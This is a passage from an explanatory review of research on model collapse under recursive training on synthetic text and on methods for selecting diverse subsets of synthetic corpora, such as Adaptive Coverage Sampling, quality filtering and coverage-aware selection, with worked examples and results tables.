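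Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting and tested for it by resetting only this part of the activations to its value in the original model. On the fine-tuning documents, the loss rose in all three models. On unrelated web text, it fell in two of them and changed no more than in control tests in the third. The constant shift helped all three models predict the fine-tuning documents but made at least two of them worse at predicting other text.

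Adding ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. As few as 4,000 weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general subject. However, the models also learned the intended (false) facts less well. This drop in learning was largest in a small Llama model, where 4,000 web texts were enough to remove the traces.

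These corpora were extremely uniform, and fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace. The researchers also did not train models on human-written documents about a single subject. Their results therefore show the effect of uniform text, whether people or models write it, and apply to synthetic corpora only to the extent that they are uniform.

### How a rare kind of text disappears

When each student writes the next student's corpus, chance alone can remove rare kinds of text. Suppose that one film review in 5,000 praises the subtitles, and a developer draws 5,000 reviews from a generator that matches human proportions perfectly. The chance that none of them mentions the subtitles is

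(1 − 1/5,000)<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 37%

Suppose also that a student reproduces the proportions in its corpus exactly. If the corpus contains no subtitle reviews, the student gives them a probability of zero, and they can't appear in any later corpus. If the corpus contains two, their probability doubles, but they can still vanish in a later round. Overall, the chance that subtitle reviews have vanished is 53% after two rounds, 63% after three and 84% after ten. A kind of review that is ten times as common has an 18% chance of vanishing within ten rounds.

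Rare kinds of review can disappear without changing the average share of the corpus that rare kinds make up together. If 1,000 equally rare kinds make up a fifth of all reviews, only about 160 of them remain after ten rounds. Those that remain still make up a fifth of the corpus on average, because some kinds grow by chance as others disappear.

Real language models differ from this example in two ways. They give some probability to text they have never seen, so a kind of text that has disappeared from the training data can return. But post-training and decoding settings that favour likely text make a model produce rare text less often than it appeared in the training data, which speeds up the loss of diversity.

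### The early experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the original distribution, from late model collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has very little variety. They prove that, in a version of the example above, the process must end with one kind of text repeated for ever. The probability that a given kind is the last one left equals its starting probability.

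Their language-model experiment used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, and Wikipedia articles. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the articles, had it continue every 64-token passage, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine rounds. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34 on real test text. When the researchers kept none of the original data, later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. When they included a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

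By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers penalised repeated phrases during generation to test whether repetition caused the collapse. Perplexity doubled, so the collapse did not depend on repeated phrases.

Both narrowing and error increased in the later models. They produced more text that the original model rated as highly probable, but also more that it would never have produced. The researchers used beam search, which contributed to the narrowing because it passes over rare continuations however large the corpus is.

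Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured the variety of model output directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M over six rounds on three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. In the first round the model learned from human text, and in each later round a fresh copy learned only from the previous model's output. The table shows, in percent, the variety in wording (the share of three-word sequences that were distinct), grammar (the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences) and meaning (the average distance between sentence embeddings).

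| Task | Measure | Human text | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Grammar | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Grammar | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Grammar | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

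Diversity of wording fell in every task, but diversity of meaning hardly changed. Grammar became much more uniform in news summaries and stories but not in abstracts.

Guo and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that diversity declines fastest in the most creative task, story writing. Between the first and sixth rounds, diversity of wording fell by 13% in stories, compared with 28% in news summaries and 39% in abstracts. Diversity of grammar fell most in stories, by 54%, but it fell almost as much in news summaries, by 50%. The tasks also used different decoder settings. News summaries had a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p threshold of 0.1, which allow very little variation in the output, whereas stories had 0.7 and 0.9.

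Much of the loss also came before any model had trained on synthetic text. In stories, diversity of wording fell by 26 points between the human text and the output of the first model, which had learned from human stories. It fell by only 6 more points over the next five rounds of training on synthetic text.

The abstracts show how a pattern in a generator's output can grow from round to round. Human abstracts in the collection often include a link to the code or data. By the third round, one abstract contained three links, and the models went on to add links repeatedly and unnaturally.

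### Replacing the human text or keeping it

In most of these experiments, each round's output replaced the previous corpus. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic, because generated text joins older text on the internet rather than replacing it. They trained small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round they either replaced the corpus with the new model's stories or added those stories to it. The loss on test stories rose from round to round when they replaced the corpus, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

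Accumulating data also enlarges the corpus, so the researchers ran a control in which each new corpus was entirely synthetic but as large as the accumulated one. The loss still rose, though more slowly, so corpus size alone doesn't explain the result. The experiment shows that keeping the original data preserves performance on that data. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in TinyStories, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model retains the tails of human writing.

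The benefit of accumulation follows from how chance errors add up. Let p be the true share of some kind of text and N the number of texts that each round contributes. The share in a sample of N texts has variance p(1 − p)/N. If each corpus replaces the last, every round adds another error of about this size, and after n rounds the variance is about n times as large. If the texts accumulate, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the pool when it arrives, so it adds only 1/k² as much variance. The total is

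(p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

and the sum in the second bracket never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This is where Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, get their title. They too find that collapse is avoidable if each model trains on the original data and all the synthetic data so far.

This argument assumes that the generator's errors are random. If a generator consistently produces too little of some kind of text, accumulation slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Suppose a rare kind of review is half as common in each generator's output as in its training corpus. The table shows how much of the original share remains.

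| Rounds of synthetic text | Each round replaces the last | All rounds accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34% |

An experiment with images suggests that such losses occur in practice. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces and let the generated images accumulate, the models kept producing faces of both sexes but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. Their error also rose slowly. A model can therefore have a low average loss even as rare features become less common in its outputs.

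### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three define it by average error, as any increase, a catastrophic increase or growth without limit. Four define it by changes in the distribution of a model's outputs, which may lose its variance, its tails or some of its main categories, or gain content that no real data contained. The other defines it as a change in how fast performance improves with more data.

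The same result can count as evidence for or against collapse, depending on how collapse is defined. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

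Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that unlimited growth in error is unlikely if developers keep their human data, but that models will lose some of the tails, the rare kinds of text. In the simplest mathematical model of the process, the number of rounds before only one kind of text remains is proportional to the size of the corpus times its entropy, a measure of its variety. With the amount of text on the public internet, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of this total collapse. But in the same mathematical model, a kind of text that appears once per corpus on average has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

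However, the theoretical analysis in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that mixing in human data does not generally remove the harm unless the synthetic share of the corpus shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers address different questions. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues compare training on a mixed corpus with training on an entirely human one of the same size, and count any lasting disadvantage as collapse. If the synthetic text differs systematically from human writing, adding more of it doesn't average out the difference.

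*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data across training rounds can prevent collapse even as the human share of the corpus approaches zero, provided that each round has enough samples and the model meets certain standard conditions. It also constructs artificial cases where those conditions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast, even though the same training method would find the right answer given enough human data.

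In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024), Xuekai Zhu and colleagues propose editing human text instead of generating whole new texts. They prove that the error then stays bounded in a simple linear model. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof requires the number of edits to shrink by a fixed proportion every round. If the first round changed 10% of the data and each later round made half as many edits as the one before, no more than 20% would ever change, so every model would still train mostly on human data. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, the share of edits fell only slightly. The objection doesn't settle whether light editing preserves more variety in practice than full generation.

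### How little human data is enough

In 2026, researchers reached very different conclusions about how much human data a model needs. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports a study in *Physical Review Letters* of exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. The study found that a single outside data point in each training set can prevent collapse, even among an unlimited number of synthetic ones. An earlier account of this work, Marsili and Roudi's *Lost in Retraining* (2025), says more cautiously that one point "may be sufficient".

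A bell curve shows what one point can and can't do. Suppose human data has variance s². In each round, someone draws N points from the current curve, adds one new human point, and fits the next curve's mean and variance to all N + 1 by maximum likelihood, the standard method. Let v be the average variance of the curve and w the average squared distance between its centre and the true one. Their values in the next round are

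v′ = (N²v + N(s² + w)) / (N + 1)²

w′ = (N²w + Nv + s²) / (N + 1)²

The values stop changing when v = 2Ns²/(3N + 1) and w = (N + 1)s²/(3N + 1). For large N these are two-thirds and one-third of s². One human point among a million synthetic ones therefore keeps the curve from shrinking to nothing, but the curve's centre still moves around and is typically more than half a standard deviation from the true centre. The human point must be new in each round. If the same point were reused, the average variance would still shrink to zero, and the curve would close in on that point.

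Preventing total collapse therefore achieves much less than staying close to human data. The gap should be even wider for language, because a corpus might lose thousands of kinds of text, and one human review in each round can restore at most a few of them. King's College London notes that the team has not yet tested its results on larger and more complex models.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of human data doesn't stop collapse, and its own analysis suggests that more is needed than earlier work implied. Guo and colleagues' experiment with stories also suggests this. They added new human stories in every round, about one for every four synthetic ones, but diversity declined almost as much as before. When they used a grammar filter to remove the lowest-rated fifth of the synthetic stories,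 diversity fell considerably more, probably because such filters favour conventional writing.

Different measures may explain the contrast with the Wikipedia experiment, where 10% of the original data was enough to keep the damage minor. Shumailov and colleagues tracked perplexity, an average that common text dominates, while Guo and colleagues tracked variety.

### Why one repetitive corpus is not evidence of collapse

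Collapse is a change from one round of training to the next, so to detect it, researchers have to compare successive models using the same measure, prompts and decoder settings. A single repetitive corpus, such as Hamilton and Mimno's stories about lighthouse keepers, shows only how narrow a generator's output is under one set of prompts.

Sharpening by post-training makes rare text less likely but does not necessarily erase it from the generator. A different prompt can recover some of it, as verbalized sampling did for Tulu 3's poems. But no prompt can recover knowledge that a model never learned because its training corpus no longer contained it.

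Training on a single synthetic corpus can still cause harm that resembles collapse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied one round of large-scale training and found that synthetic textbooks led to notably higher loss on other kinds of text, especially when the corpus was small. But the right kind of synthetic text, mixed with human writing in a suitable proportion, did more good than harm, even though it covered a narrower range of word sequences.

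## Selecting a diverse subset of a synthetic corpus

A developer with a repetitive corpus can downsample it by training on only a selected part. This takes little compute because it requires no new text. But downsampling only changes the proportions of what the generator wrote, so it can't add kinds of text the generator never produced.

Tavakkol and colleagues designed Adaptive Coverage Sampling (ACS) to select a diverse subset of a synthetic corpus. It searches for a small subset such that nearly every text in the corpus is either in the subset or closely resembles a text that is.

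### How Adaptive Coverage Sampling works

The developer chooses the number of texts to keep, k, and a target coverage, c. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every text. Tavakkol and colleagues used Gecko, an embedding model from Google.
2. Link two texts as neighbours if their cosine similarity is above a threshold.
3. Pick the text with the most uncovered neighbours. Mark it and its neighbours as covered, set them aside, and repeat until there are k picks.
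4. Calculate the coverage. If it reaches the target, try a higher threshold. If it falls short, try a lower one.

If D is the corpus, H is the set of picks, and N<sub>i</sub> contains text i and its neighbours, then

coverage = |⋃<sub>i∈H</sub> N<sub>i</sub>| / |D|

Step 4 is a binary search for the highest threshold that still reaches the target. Each trial halves the range of possible thresholds. A higher threshold is better because each selected text then more closely resembles the texts it represents.

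The search depends on coverage never decreasing as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold only adds links, so any given set of k texts covers at least as much as before, and so does the best possible set.

However, finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large corpus. The greedy rule in step 3 is a fast approximation, but lowering the threshold can reduce its coverage. Suppose that text A has three neighbours, text B has three others, and text C has none. With two picks, the greedy rule takes A and B and covers eight of the nine texts. Now suppose that a lower threshold links C to two of A's neighbours and two of B's. C has the most neighbours, so the rule takes it first, and the best second pick adds only two more texts, for a total of seven. Tavakkol and colleagues looked for such drops in coverage in film reviews and in 1,000 images of handwritten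 digits and found none.

They also limit the number of neighbours that a text can have to

d<sub>max</sub> = 2c|D|/k

To cover a fraction c of a corpus D with k picks, each pick must cover c|D|/k texts on average, and the limit on each text's neighbours is twice that. If a developer keeps 500 of 5,000 reviews with a coverage target of 0.9, each review can have at most 18 neighbours. Tavakkol and colleagues introduced the limit to save memory and to stop one text from representing a large part of the corpus. It also preserves some of the weight of common texts, which is a compromise between keeping the generator's proportions and giving every distinct text equal weight. For example, covering a group of 250 near-identical reviews takes at least 14 picks under this limit, but could take one without it. Those 14 picks make up 2.8% of the subset, while the group makes up 5% of the corpus.

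Finally, the threshold can't go below 0.707, the cosine of a 45-degree angle. Without this floor, any number of picks could reach any coverage target, because a low enough threshold links a single text to the whole corpus. If the target can't be reached at the floor, the method returns the k texts it picks at 0.707, even though their coverage is below the target. The floor may still be lenient, since about half of the pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' study of metaphors would still be linked at 0.707, though the floor could be stricter with Gecko.

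### Ten reviews by hand

Suppose a corpus contains six similar positive film reviews, three similar negative ones, and one mixed review that praises the acting but not the story. The cosines are invented:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two positive reviews | 0.92 |
| Two negative reviews | 0.88 |
| Mixed and positive | 0.78 |
| Mixed and negative | 0.74 |
| Positive and negative | 0.60 |

The developer wants two reviews with a coverage of 0.9. The limit is 2 × 0.9 × 10/2 = 9 neighbours, which has no effect on a corpus this small. The table shows how much two reviews cover at different thresholds.

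| Threshold | Linked reviews | Reviews covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | None | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.89 | Positive with positive | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.85 | Also negative with negative | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | Also mixed with positive | 10 | 1.0 |

The search settles just below 0.88. The greedy rule picks a positive review, which covers six reviews, and then a negative one, which covers three. It leaves out the mixed review, which has no neighbours. Positive reviews fall from 60% of the corpus to 50% of the subset, negative reviews rise from 30% to 50%, and mixed reviews fall from 10% to zero.

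Raising the target to 1.0 might not bring the mixed review back into the subset. The search would then settle just below 0.78, where the mixed review is linked to all six positive ones. The mixed review and each positive review would each cover seven reviews, so they would tie for the first pick. If a positive review were picked, it would count as representing the mixed one, which would still be left out.

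Keeping a third review works better. With k = 3 and the original coverage target, the search again settles just below 0.88, and the subset contains one review of each kind. Whether a rare text is kept can therefore depend more on subset size than on the coverage target.

### Outliers as noise and as rare cases

This behaviour conflicts with one reason for using the method. Tavakkol and colleagues say that generators produce too few unusual opinions, yet they describe the texts that ACS leaves uncovered as typically outliers or less informative examples. With 5,000 reviews and a coverage of 0.9, ACS leaves about 500 without a representative. Some may be garbled, while others may be the unusual opinions that the corpus lacks. Both kinds have few neighbours, so they can't be distinguished by their links.

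To find the best target coverage, Tavakkol and colleagues fixed the subset size, varied the coverage and trained a model on each subset. With 200 or 400 images of handwritten digits, accuracy rose until coverage reached about 0.8 and fell as it approached 1.0. Accuracy on film reviews was noisier but also dropped at 1.0. Performance was generally best at a coverage of 0.7 to 0.9, and they used 0.9 in their main tests. One of those tests used film reviews from the same benchmark, so the setting may suit that task unusually well.

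They suggest that accuracy drops because full coverage brings noisy examples into the subset. The ten reviews suggest another possible cause. To reach full coverage, the search lowers the threshold for the whole corpus, so common texts also get less accurate representatives. The outliers may not even enter the subset. A more direct test would keep the threshold fixed, replace some selected texts with uncovered ones and train again.

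Average scores also hide the harm from losing rare cases. If one test review in 100 is mixed, a classifier that gets every mixed review wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

### Tests against random selection

Tavakkol and colleagues tested ACS on three of Ding and colleagues' synthetic corpora. The first was the 5,000 film reviews, and the second was 5,120 sentences from the relation task, 80 for each of the 64 relations. The third was for entity recognition (labelling the names in a text) and contained sentences about AI with 14 types of name. The student model was BERT, and each subset's result is the average of five training runs with different random starting values.

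The researchers compared ACS with random selection and with k-means, which selected the text nearest each cluster's centre. On film reviews and relations, ACS had the higher F1 score at every subset size. A student trained on about 10% of the corpus, selected by ACS, matched one trained on all of it. For relations, every student made three passes through its data, so the student with a tenth of the examples also had about a tenth as many training steps. The ACS subsets also had lower self-BLEU scores than the others.

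In entity recognition, ACS again matched the full corpus with about 10% of the data, while random selection and k-means needed about 17%. Most of the reduction therefore didn't depend on ACS, since random selection could already remove about 83% of the corpus, and ACS removed only about 7% more.

Tavakkol and colleagues also report that some subsets did better than the full corpus, but they show these gains only in graphs, without giving numbers. The evidence that a tenth of the corpus is enough is therefore stronger than the evidence that a subset can do better than the whole. In a later abstract, they write that subsets of 10 to 30% match or exceed the full data, again without giving the size of any gain.

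The experiments did not include human-written corpora of the same size, so the results don't establish that the discarded 90% was redundant because a model wrote it. A small classifier may need only a few hundred examples to learn a simple task, whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Removing near-duplicates and scoring quality

Developers of large models often take a simpler approach and delete texts that are too similar to others. In *Every FLOP Counts*, the Ling Team (2025) at Ant Group describe the fine-tuning data for two language models, the larger with 290 billion parameters. They found redundancy in their synthetic data, especially in code, where answers often followed similar patterns. They embedded the prompts and answers and removed examples with high cosine similarity. Removing the most similar 10 to 20% did not harm the model's main abilities.

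The Ling Team give no scores for this comparison. Their finding suggests the deleted examples contributed little, but not that deleting them improved the model. They also tried expanding their preference data with repeated prompts that had different answers, and performance fell slightly.

Deduplication keeps every outlier because it fixes the similarity threshold and lets the size of the subset vary. If a developer removed reviews from the set of ten until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.85, one positive review, one negative review and the mixed review would remain. ACS may have to drop some outliers because it adjusts the threshold to reach a fixed subset size. Neither method checks the quality of the outliers it keeps.

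In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used quality scoring to filter the 52,002 synthetic instruction-answer pairs in Alpaca. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 pairs (17.75%) that scored at least 4.5. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the filtered set, the full set and a random set of the same size as the filtered one.

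On all four collections of test instructions, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the models trained on the filtered set. People agreed in a smaller comparison of the 13-billion-parameter models, in which the model trained on the filtered set won on 63 of 160 prompts, lost on 33 and tied on 64. The benefit was smaller on standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 after training on the filtered set, 40.9 on the full set and 36.9 on the random set. On the other three tests, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered set beat the one trained on the full set by less than a point.

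ChatGPT rated each example separately, so the filter did not address repetition. It would keep ten similar film reviews if each was well written and correctly labelled. Filtering can also make a rare category rarer. Chen and colleagues kept only 85 of Alpaca's 718 examples about programming languages, when the average rate would have kept about 127. They link this to weak results on coding instructions, where the filtered model had no advantage. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, it scored 12.2 against 11.7 for the model trained on the full set, a difference of less than one problem.

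The same filter passed only 2,996 examples, or 20%, of the human-written Dolly collection. The large share that failed in Alpaca therefore does not measure how much worse synthetic text is.

Tavakkol and colleagues write that ACS needs less data than *AlpaGasus*, 6.7% against 17%. These percentages are not comparable, because the first comes from small classifiers with narrow tasks and the second from general assistants. The 6.7% is also lower than the roughly 10% in Tavakkol and colleagues' own results.

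### Coverage against difficulty

Other researchers select the examples that a model finds hardest, on the theory that it has little to learn from easy ones. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five measures of difficulty, including perplexity and measures of how a model's confidence or gradients changed during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three collections of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Random selection often matched or beat the difficulty measures.

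To explain this, the researchers embedded the examples, sorted them into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the full data, P, with its share of the subset, Q. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ<sub>j</sub> P(j) log(P(j)/M(j)) + ½ Σ<sub>j</sub> Q(j) log(Q(j)/M(j))

where M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the full data. Its rank correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so less representative subsets tended to give worse results. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether this relationship is causal.

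They call this property coverage, but unlike coverage in ACS, it rewards a subset for reproducing the proportions of the full data. For the ten reviews, the divergence is 0.050 for the ACS subset, which has no mixed review, and 0.053 for a subset with one review of each kind. A subset of only positive reviews scores 0.16. The divergence is therefore much higher for a badly lopsided subset but barely changes when the mixed review is lost. A subset that matches a full synthetic corpus also keeps the generator's imbalance. Random selection does this by design, so its success on the multiple-choice questions, which people wrote, may not carry over to a repetitive synthetic corpus.

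Pandia and colleagues also tested selecting k examples by grouping the data into k clusters and drawing one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice questions, this did about as well as random selection, though its results improved more steadily as the subset grew. It was more useful on a sample of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which covers many subjects and includes human-written and synthetic text. The table shows scores for OLMo 2 7B. BBH is a set of hard reasoning problems.

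| Test | All data | Random, 5% | Clusters, 5% | Random, 25% | Clusters, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.2 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| BBH | 48.5 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval | 45.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

Across these three tests and five subset sizes, the cluster method beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. On MMLU, every method scored between 59.6 and 62.7 at every subset size, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. On HumanEval the differences are larger, and even the best subset scored 5.7 points below the full data. The Ling Team found synthetic code especially redundant, but deleting a tenth or a fifth of the most similar examples is much safer than keeping only a quarter.

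Selecting by difficulty failed badly for very small subsets. With 1% of the data, the model scored 11.5 on BBH when trained on the examples with the highest perplexity, and 47.4 when trained on a random sample. Taking the hardest example from each cluster didn't help either. Most of the difficulty measures also require training a model on the full dataset first, which uses much of the compute that selecting a subset is meant to save. The cluster method only requires running the model once over the data to compute embeddings.

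### When coverage alone is enough

None of these uses of coverage filters out the generator's mistakes. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* works out when this matters for a linear model trained jointly on human-labelled and synthetic examples.

Take one feature of the task, such as how irony affects a review's rating. Let s be the share of the model's information about it that comes from synthetic examples. If random errors are no more common in the synthetic labels than in the human ones, the benefit of adding the synthetic examples is proportional to

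σ²s − η²s²

Here σ² measures random error in the labels and η² measures systematic error, such as always labeling ironic praise as positive. The σ²s term is the gain from extra information, and the η²s² term is the harm from learning the generator's systematic error. The table shows the results when σ² is 1.

| Systematic error η² | Best synthetic share | Synthetic examples do harm above |
|---|---|---|
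| 0 | As high as possible | Never |
| 1 | 50% | Never |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 25% |

In the top row, the synthetic labels are as reliable as the human ones, so coverage alone is enough for selecting examples. The value of another example depends only on how much it adds to what the model already has. When the synthetic labels contain systematic error, adding more synthetic text often makes the model worse beyond some point. For a given mistake, η² grows with the number of relevant human-labelled examples, so the same mistake can be tolerable for a developer with little human data and harmful for one with more.

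In an experiment with photographs, the best number of model-labelled images to use depended on how accurate the labels were. The researchers had 3,000 correctly labelled images and up to 24,000 more labelled by another model. When 88.9% of the model's labels were correct, the best result came from using all 24,000, a ratio of eight model-labelled images to each correctly labelled one. When 83.6% were correct, the best ratio was only 0.95 to one. A rule based on coverage alone would have used all 24,000 in both cases.

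The researchers also added label errors to real sentences. Coverage distinguished helpful from harmful examples hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, while their full formula reached 0.99. But coverage was bound to do badly in this test, because the examples came in pairs with identical coverage scores that differed only in the errors already present in the training data. The test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often coverage is misleading in practice.

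For language models, the researchers turned the theory into a selection method, Training-Aware Target Coverage (TATC). They start with a model fine-tuned on human-labelled examples and set aside other such examples as a probe. For each synthetic example, they estimate how much one training step on it would reduce the loss on the probe. To choose the nth example, they consider only the 2n examples with the largest estimated reductions and take the one that adds the most coverage. TATC measures coverage by how well the training data represents the kinds of question in the probe, whereas ACS measures how much of the synthetic corpus the subset represents.

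TATC was tested on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The student, a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, had already trained on 2,048 problems from the collection, and the probe contained another 512. The synthetic pool had 4,096 worked solutions. An automatic checker had confirmed 65% of them, but TATC did not use its results. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 held-out problems after further training on 128 selected solutions, averaged over three runs.

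| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TATC | 87.34% |
| OptimSyn (estimated training effect) | 86.07% |
| Coverage of the probe only | 85.19% |

TATC beat coverage alone by 2.15 points, or about 22 problems. With 512 solutions, the gap grew to 2.99 points, but OptimSyn did as well as TATC. Since OptimSyn ranks examples by their estimated effect on training and ignores coverage, that estimate probably accounts for most of TATC's advantage over coverage alone. The researchers did not test the obvious alternative of discarding every solution that failed the checker and then selecting for coverage. In maths and programming, that would be simpler and would not require a probe.

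No such checker exists for opinions. According to the theory, if the human-labelled data contains no examples of a certain kind, a developer can't tell from the synthetic examples alone whether their labels for it are right. If the human-labelled data has no ironic reviews, for example, the generator could be labelling them correctly or getting them systematically wrong. Adding them would help the student in the first case but could harm it in the second. A developer who wants to keep the outliers that ACS discards therefore needs some human-labelled examples of the same kind to judge which are worth keeping.

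## Whether selection closes the gap with human-written data

Tavakkol and colleagues hoped that selecting a diverse subset would bring a student model's performance closer to that of a model trained on human-written data, but they compared their subsets only with one another and with the full synthetic corpus. Ding and colleagues, who made the synthetic corpora, had also trained BERT on human-written text. Their results show how large the gap was before any selection and suggest some of its causes.

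### Text and labels

Ding and colleagues made similar comparisons on film reviews and other tasks using text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in November 2022. The student was always BERT. The table shows accuracy for film reviews and F1 for the other tasks. In the laptop task, the student has to find each feature a customer mentions, the opinion about it and whether that opinion is positive.

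| Task | Examples | Human text, human labels | Human text, GPT-3 labels | GPT-3 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3,000 | 88.47 | 87.75 | 73.81 |
| Laptop reviews | 906 (1,000 for GPT-3 text) | 59.32 | 50.26 | 29.83 |
| Relations | 12,800 | 84.95 | not tested at this size | 67.71 |

On film reviews, the labels account for 0.72 points of the gap with human-written data and the text accounts for the other 13.94, or about 95%. On laptop reviews, the text accounts for about 69% of the gap.

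When GPT-3 classified the sentiment of the test reviews directly, it got 95.77% right, more than BERT did even after training on all 67,349 human-labelled examples. Much of this ability did not carry over to models trained on reviews that GPT-3 wrote.

This subtraction can't fully separate the effect of the text from the effect of the labels. GPT-3 labelled existing human reviews, but it generated its own reviews to fit labels it was given. A review generated for a negative label might not read as negative, and the 0.72 points do not measure that kind of error. Some of the 13.94 points may therefore come from wrong labels.

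The generated text differed from the test set in kind as well as in variety. Many SST2 reviews are short fragments that name no film or person, such as "a smile on your face". When Ding and colleagues gave GPT-3 names from the film world, taken from the public database Wikidata, accuracy fell to 68.04%, which they attribute to the mismatch with SST2. On laptop reviews, the same technique reduced F1 from 29.83 to 11.38. They also found that GPT-3's laptop reviews tended to state opinions explicitly, so even a diverse selection of them would contain few implied opinions.

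Labelling can be the larger problem in other tasks. When GPT-3 had to choose among 64 relations, it labelled human-written sentences so badly that the student trained on its labels reached an F1 of only 0.18 out of 100 with the best of five prompts. Generation avoided this problem because GPT-3 was given the relation and wrote a sentence to express it, but the student trained on those sentences still scored 17 points below the human-written baseline.

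Synthetic text did better than human-written text in entity recognition, but there was much more of it. A student trained on 3,000 generated sentences had an F1 of 47.22, and one trained on 100 human-written and human-labelled sentences had 42.00. GPT-3 had also used names from Wikidata to write its sentences, which helped because the task is to recognise names. Without those names, 3,000 generated sentences gave 41.35. As with relations, the advantage of synthetic text is that it costs less, not that it works better at equal size.

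The origin of the text also matters when developers train general assistants. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) paired human-written instructions with model-written answers. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fine-tuned on this data did better than ones fine-tuned on Magpie, a family of datasets in which models wrote the instructions too. But an OLMo 2 model did slightly worse overall with this data than with one of the Magpie datasets, though it did better on the first turn of a conversation.

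### What a matching subset establishes

The student model reached about the same F1 when trained on a tenth of the synthetic corpus, selected for coverage, as when trained on all of it, so it did not need the rest. But selection did not close the gap with human-written data that Ding and colleagues measured, because the subset would have had to beat the full corpus by that amount.

Students trained on 3,000 and 6,000 generated film reviews had accuracies of 73.81% and 76.55%, so one trained on the 5,000 that Tavakkol and colleagues used might reach roughly 76%. A student trained on a subset of those reviews that only matched this accuracy would still be about 12 points below the student trained on 3,000 human-written reviews.

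The remaining gap can't be calculated exactly, because Tavakkol and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy. Suppose half the test reviews are positive. A classifier that correctly labels 75% of the positive reviews and 75% of the negative ones has an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 75. Another that correctly labels 95% of the positive reviews but only 55% of the negative ones has the same accuracy, but its F1 for positive reviews is about 79. The relation task also has a mismatch in size, because Tavakkol and colleagues used 5,120 generated sentences and Ding and colleagues give no human-written baseline at that size.

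A subset can also match the full corpus more easily when extra synthetic examples add little. In entity recognition, doubling the generated data from 1,500 to 3,000 sentences lowered F1 from 42.63 to 41.35, so half the data was enough to match the full set.

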